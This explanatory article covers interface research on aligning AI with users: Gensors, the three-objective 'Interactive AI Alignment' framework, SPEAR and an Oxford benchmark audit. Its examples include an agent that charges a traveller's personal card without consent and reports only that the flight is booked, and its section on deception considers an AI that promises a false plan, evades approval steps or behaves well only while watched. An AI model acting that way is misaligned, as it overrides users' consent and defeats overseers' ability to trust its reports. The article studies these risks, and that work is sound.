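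Gensors lets people decide what an AI should look for in a camera feed. For example, a parent might ask it to warn them if their toddler might damage something. The program can suggest criteria, such as whether fragile objects are in view or anything is close to falling, and the parent can add others. Every three seconds, a fast model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, checks recent camera images against each criterion separately. The results appear as green or red labels, which the parent can click for an explanation. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then assesses the results together and gives an overall answer. The parent can replace this step with a fixed rule, such as requiring every criterion to pass.

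This is a chain of two steps, and the first uses something like ConstitutionMaker's principles. Changing one criterion doesn't affect how the program checks the others. If words aren't enough, the user can add photographs. The program also suggests ways to test each criterion, such as partly hiding a coin behind a larger object to see if the program still detects the coin as a choking hazard.

Twelve Google employees tried Gensors at home and compared it with an editor for a single prompt. They made one sensor for a messy desk and, imagining themselves as new parents, another for dangers to a toddler. They rated Gensors higher for control (6.3 out of 7, against 4.5), for understanding what the model could detect (6.1 against 4.2) and for communicating what they wanted (6.4 against 4.2). They also rated it higher for ease of testing, but the difference was not significant.

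The separate criteria were meant to help with problems like one man had using the ordinary editor. He wanted an empty drink can to count as clutter, but the sensor kept reporting a clean desk. He wondered if the model was interpreting "hats and food waste" as requiring both, so he changed "and" to "or". That worked only briefly, and he couldn't tell whether the problem was his wording or the model.

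The suggested criteria helped people notice things they had overlooked. Many hadn't thought of uncovered electrical outlets as a danger to toddlers until the program listed them. But one participant found the suggestions "too easy to say yes to" and thought they might stop people from working out what they cared about.

The models also produced false information. After comparing a participant's example pictures, Gensors wrongly identified a toilet in her bedroom and suggested checking whether the lid was closed. Both tools' verdicts sometimes switched back and forth when nothing in the room had changed. Three participants thought this meant that the model was unsure and that they needed to make their instructions clearer.

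People felt more in control of a toddler alarm, but Liu and colleagues did not report how often the sensors were right, and they left the problems of running one in a real home to later work. A parent therefore can't judge from the study whether to rely on the alarm.

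## How did he connect interface design with AI alignment?

The tools Terry made with Cai and Wu each dealt with part of a larger problem. ConstitutionMaker helped people state what they wanted, AI Chains let them change how a model carried it out, and SMILY's controls helped doctors tell whether a surprising result was a mistake. In *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (2023), Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues combined these concerns in one framework, which they described in terms of AI alignment. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Interactive AI Alignment*.

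Terry connected the two fields because he considered the goals of alignment "not dissimilar" to those of people who design new interfaces to AI, a view he gave in a seminar abstract that MIT CSAIL posted.

### Describing an outcome instead of choosing an operation

The scheme starts from three steps in using any computer program: the user provides input, the system processes it, and the user assesses the output. The cognitive scientist and design writer Donald Norman had described two gaps in this cycle, the gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation. Feedforward helps people cross the gulf of execution. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system shows and the user's understanding of its state.

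A user who has found GIMP's "desaturate" command has crossed the first gulf, but faces the second if they can't tell whether the command changed the whole picture or only one layer.

With generative AI, the user's first step is to describe an outcome. The AI then chooses the operations, which a GIMP user would have to find in the menus. But the AI may misread the description, use a method the user would have rejected, or return more than the user has time to check. Terry and his co-authors set an objective for each of these problems.

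### The three objectives

They explain the objectives through the example of asking an AI that writes code to "Write a TODO app", meaning a program for keeping a list of tasks.

**Specification alignment** means that the user can efficiently and reliably tell the AI what outcome they want, check how the AI has interpreted it, and correct the interpretation. For example, if a user requests an app without specifying its platform, features or look, the AI might reply that it will write a basic version in JavaScript and HTML, with buttons for adding and deleting items. The user can then correct the plan or add constraints, such as requiring code that a beginner could understand.

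This objective covers only how the system interprets the user's request, not the quality of what it produces. An image generator that omits things the user asked for does badly on it, even if its pictures are photorealistic.

**Process alignment** means that the user can see and influence how the AI does the work. The AI might list the software libraries and coding style it plans to use and let the user change them. Terry and colleagues divide this objective in two. "Means alignment" concerns whether the method is acceptable, for example in cost, safety or ethics. A user might tell the AI not to reproduce code from its training data without attribution. "Control alignment" concerns whether the user has practical controls over particular steps, such as an editable outline of the program.

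The distinction matters more when an AI can act. In *SPEAR*, Tao Long and Lydia Chilton of Columbia University give the example of an agent booking a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent uses the traveller's saved personal card and reports only that the flight is booked. The agent has completed the task in a way the traveller never agreed to.

**Evaluation alignment** means that the user can verify and understand the result. Running the app in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little harm, would show whether its buttons work. Comments in the code, a summary or a diagram would help the user understand it. Understanding the result is much harder than verifying it, since a person can confirm that an app works without being able to read its code. In the paper's example, experts at first thought a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's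 Go-playing program, was a mistake, and they needed detailed analysis to see that it was excellent.

The first version of the paper called this objective "evaluation support" because it involves helping the user rather than changing what the AI does.

Users don't have to agree on all this with the AI before it starts. Terry and colleagues point out that it can be quicker to generate some code and fix it than to write a detailed specification. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, suggests code as people type, and they can ignore the bad suggestions. But when an action is costly, has safety implications or can't be undone, the user should be able to check the plan first.

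Agreement after the fact also partly addresses the difficulty that the AlphaEvolve mathematicians raised, since people who can't state their goal at the start can refine it once they have seen a result. The paper calls for "appropriate levels of alignment" but gives no rule for finding them, so the designer still has to judge how much agreement is enough.

### The Process Gulf and surrogate processes

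Norman's gulfs correspond to the first and last objectives. For the middle one, Terry and colleagues added the Process Gulf, the gap between how a person would produce something and how an AI does. Many image generators, for example, start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. Hardly anyone makes pictures that way, so direct access to the generator's steps would help an illustrator little.

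Their proposed way across is a surrogate process, a simplified and separately derived version of the AI's process that the user can control. Their main example is a research system for spreadsheets, which works like this:

1. The user asks for a calculation in ordinary language.
2. A model writes the code, which stays hidden.
3. The system converts the code into pseudocode, here a list of steps in plain language, by a fixed procedure.
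4. The user edits a step, and the system generates new code from the edited list.

The list serves all three objectives by showing how the system interpreted the request, giving the user a way to change the method, and making the result easier to understand. In a study by the system's developers, participants found the list useful for understanding the code and for debugging.

AI Chains also gave people steps to edit, but those were the steps the model carried out. A surrogate is a reconstruction made after the AI has produced its output, and Terry and colleagues acknowledge that it may lose some detail. If it does, people would be editing a description that doesn't quite match what the AI did.

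### Evidence from existing systems

Terry and colleagues applied the scheme to four existing systems: the spreadsheet program, Copilot, and the image generators Midjourney and PromptPaint. They did not run an experiment of their own.

Midjourney lets users pick the most promising of several images and ask for variations on it, much as Side Views let people click on a preview. Another command highlights the words in a prompt that had the most influence. Terry and colleagues counted both as help with specification. They were less impressed by Midjourney's process controls. The "chaos" setting affects how varied the images are, but the interface lacks feedforward, meaning that it doesn't show what a particular value will do.

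PromptPaint, a research system, goes further by letting users blend prompts as if mixing paint, or have one prompt guide the first third of the image generation process and another guide the rest. Neither image generator had a feature for checking the results, although people can usually judge a picture at a glance. The paper suggests linking each object in the prompt to its place in the image.

These analyses show that the scheme can describe different products and suggest features they lack. They don't show that using it helps designers make better products. Terry's experiments offer some indirect support, since people generally felt more in control when they could inspect and correct a model's work. But none of those experiments tested the scheme. The pathologists who used SMILY also trusted it more without becoming measurably more accurate, so an interface could meet the three objectives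 to its users' satisfaction without reducing their mistakes.

### Deception and loss of control

The paper focuses on one person using one AI, so it has little about AI safety, deceptive AI, or specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose.

The scheme offers only limited help against deception or loss of control, because much of it depends on what the AI reports about itself. An AI that intended to do something else could still promise a basic TODO app, and the user would be agreeing to a false plan. A surrogate process has a similar weakness, since it can show one way of reaching the AI's result but not why the AI chose that result.

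Some of the mechanisms require less trust in the AI. Because the spreadsheet system converts code to pseudocode by a fixed procedure, the model can't describe its code misleadingly at that step. A sandbox shows what a program does when it runs, whatever the AI said about it. An approval step before an irreversible action can prevent harm if the AI can't get around it. These safeguards are useful against ordinary errors, but the paper doesn't cover an AI that behaves well only while someone is checking.

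The revised version also acknowledges that people may never fully bridge any of the three gulfs with very advanced AI. This is a serious limit because users need more help judging an AI's work the further its abilities exceed their own.

Terry and colleagues reply that methods for training AI could also help the people who use it. One is debate, in which AIs argue against each other and a human judges the exchange. Another, recursive reward modelling, trains AI assistants to help people evaluate a large piece of work one part at a time. For example, a person might assess summaries of how a novel's characters develop instead of the whole novel. Terry and colleagues expect both methods to lead to output that users can evaluate more easily.

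The paper doesn't test this prediction, which also depends on the methods working. If a debating AI can mislead the human judge during training, it can presumably mislead a user later.

Interface design can also inform how models are trained. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) applies evaluation alignment to the interfaces that collect human feedback on a model's output. If raters misunderstand an answer, their feedback can train the model incorrectly.

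### Bidirectional alignment

The three objectives mostly concern getting an AI to do what a person wants, but people also change as they use AI. Midjourney's users, for example, learn which words work in prompts. Bidirectional alignment is the view that alignment includes both fitting AI to people and helping people understand and adapt to AI.

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, based on a review of over 400 papers from January 2019 to January 2024 in HCI, machine learning, language technology and other fields. One half of the resulting framework, "align AI to humans", covers familiar work on choosing values, collecting feedback and training models. The other half, "align humans to AI", covers how people learn what AI can do, decide when to rely on it and change their behaviour in response.

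In the review, the second phrase includes learning to criticise AI and auditing systems already in use, so it does not mean simply accepting whatever AI does. Shen and her co-authors found large gaps in research on long-term interaction, modelling human values, and mutual understanding between people and AI.

Hua Shen led the project, and the review lists Terry as an advisor. Its co-authors also include Savvas Petridis, first author of the ConstitutionMaker paper, and Meredith Ringel Morris. The review takes its definition of alignment from Terry's 2023 paper, and the later version of that paper cites the review for the term "bidirectional". Because the two papers share authors and cite each other, they are better read as one line of thinking than as independent support for one another.

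*SPEAR*, by Long and Chilton, combines them, keeping Terry's three objectives and adding two that concern use over time. "Adaptation" covers what an agent should carry forward from past interactions, and "recalibration" covers how people adjust their trust and expectations.

Long and Chilton illustrate both with a traveller who tells the agent that a different airport is fine if it saves at least $100. If the agent stores this as a permanent rule, it may keep choosing that airport after the traveller's priorities have changed. If it stores nothing, the traveller may wrongly assume it will remember. They suggest the agent should say whether a preference applies to one booking or to future trips as well. They argue that people can adapt to an AI and still misunderstand it, so greater trust is not in itself a sign of better alignment.

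### The Oxford audit

In May 2026, Varad Vishwarupe and three colleagues at the University of Oxford used Terry's objectives to examine benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Their paper, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turns the three objectives into scoring criteria and adds five more, including remembering context and adapting to a particular user. Two trained coders from outside the team separately gave each benchmark a 0 for any criterion it ignored, a 1 for any it covered partly or incidentally, and a 2 for any it explicitly measured.

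None of the 11 benchmarks scored above 0 for helping users check an answer. Several use other AI models to judge answers and explain their verdicts, but those explanations are meant for the people running the test. Only τ-bench got even partial credit for letting users steer the process. It tests agents that use software tools while following a company's policies, so it includes a process, but users control it only indirectly. The benchmarks did better on specification, where six scored at least 1, although only Rifts, which tests whether a model asks for clarification when it should, scored 2.

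The specification scores are also the least certain. The coders agreed on only eight of the 11, which gives a kappa of 0.577, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Across all eight criteria, kappa was 0.85. The coders had trouble deciding whether a benchmark measured clarification or only included some, so the idea may need a sharper definition before people can score it reliably.

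Vishwarupe and colleagues then added five more benchmarks and again gave none of them credit for checking. One coder had given HELM, a broad set of tests, partial credit for its measures of explanation, but the team settled on 0. They usually took the lower score in borderline cases and described this as conservative, but lower scores favour their own argument that the benchmarks leave things out. The result for the original 11 is firmer, because both coders independently gave all of them 0 for checking.

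#### The 180 transcripts

The team also tested whether added instructions could make a model do what the benchmarks don't measure. They gave three models the same 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. One set was for a plain chatbot. The second told the model to clarify the request, and the third told it to propose a plan and wait for confirmation. The fourth told it to help the user check the answer by stating its confidence and assumptions and suggesting ways to verify them. The coders did not know which instructions had produced which transcript.

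These are the average scores for help with checking, out of 2, on the 12 questions that left out important details:

| Model | Plain chatbot | Told to help with checking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.50 |

With the added instructions, Claude got the maximum score on every question, while GPT-4o's average didn't change. Llama's score fell, but the differences in its scores across the four sets of instructions were not statistically significant. A designer therefore can't assume that a prompt that makes one model's answers easier to check will do the same for another.

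The GPT-4o result is a little puzzling, because Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the instructions with a GPT-4o answer that would earn full marks. Asked about taking potassium with a blood-pressure drug, the model gives its confidence, its assumptions and a blood test that would settle the matter. The example was not part of the blinded test, but it suggests that the model could follow the instructions at least sometimes. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to newer models.

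The coders judged only whether an answer contained aids for checking it. No users took part, so the test didn't show whether people would use those aids or catch more errors with them. The audit also doesn't validate Terry's scheme, because it assumes the three objectives and examines only whether benchmarks cover them. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that criteria from another branch of alignment research would have produced a different audit. They have proposed a larger study in which people would work with the same model under each set of instructions, and the researchers would measure whether participants' trust in the model matched how often it was right.
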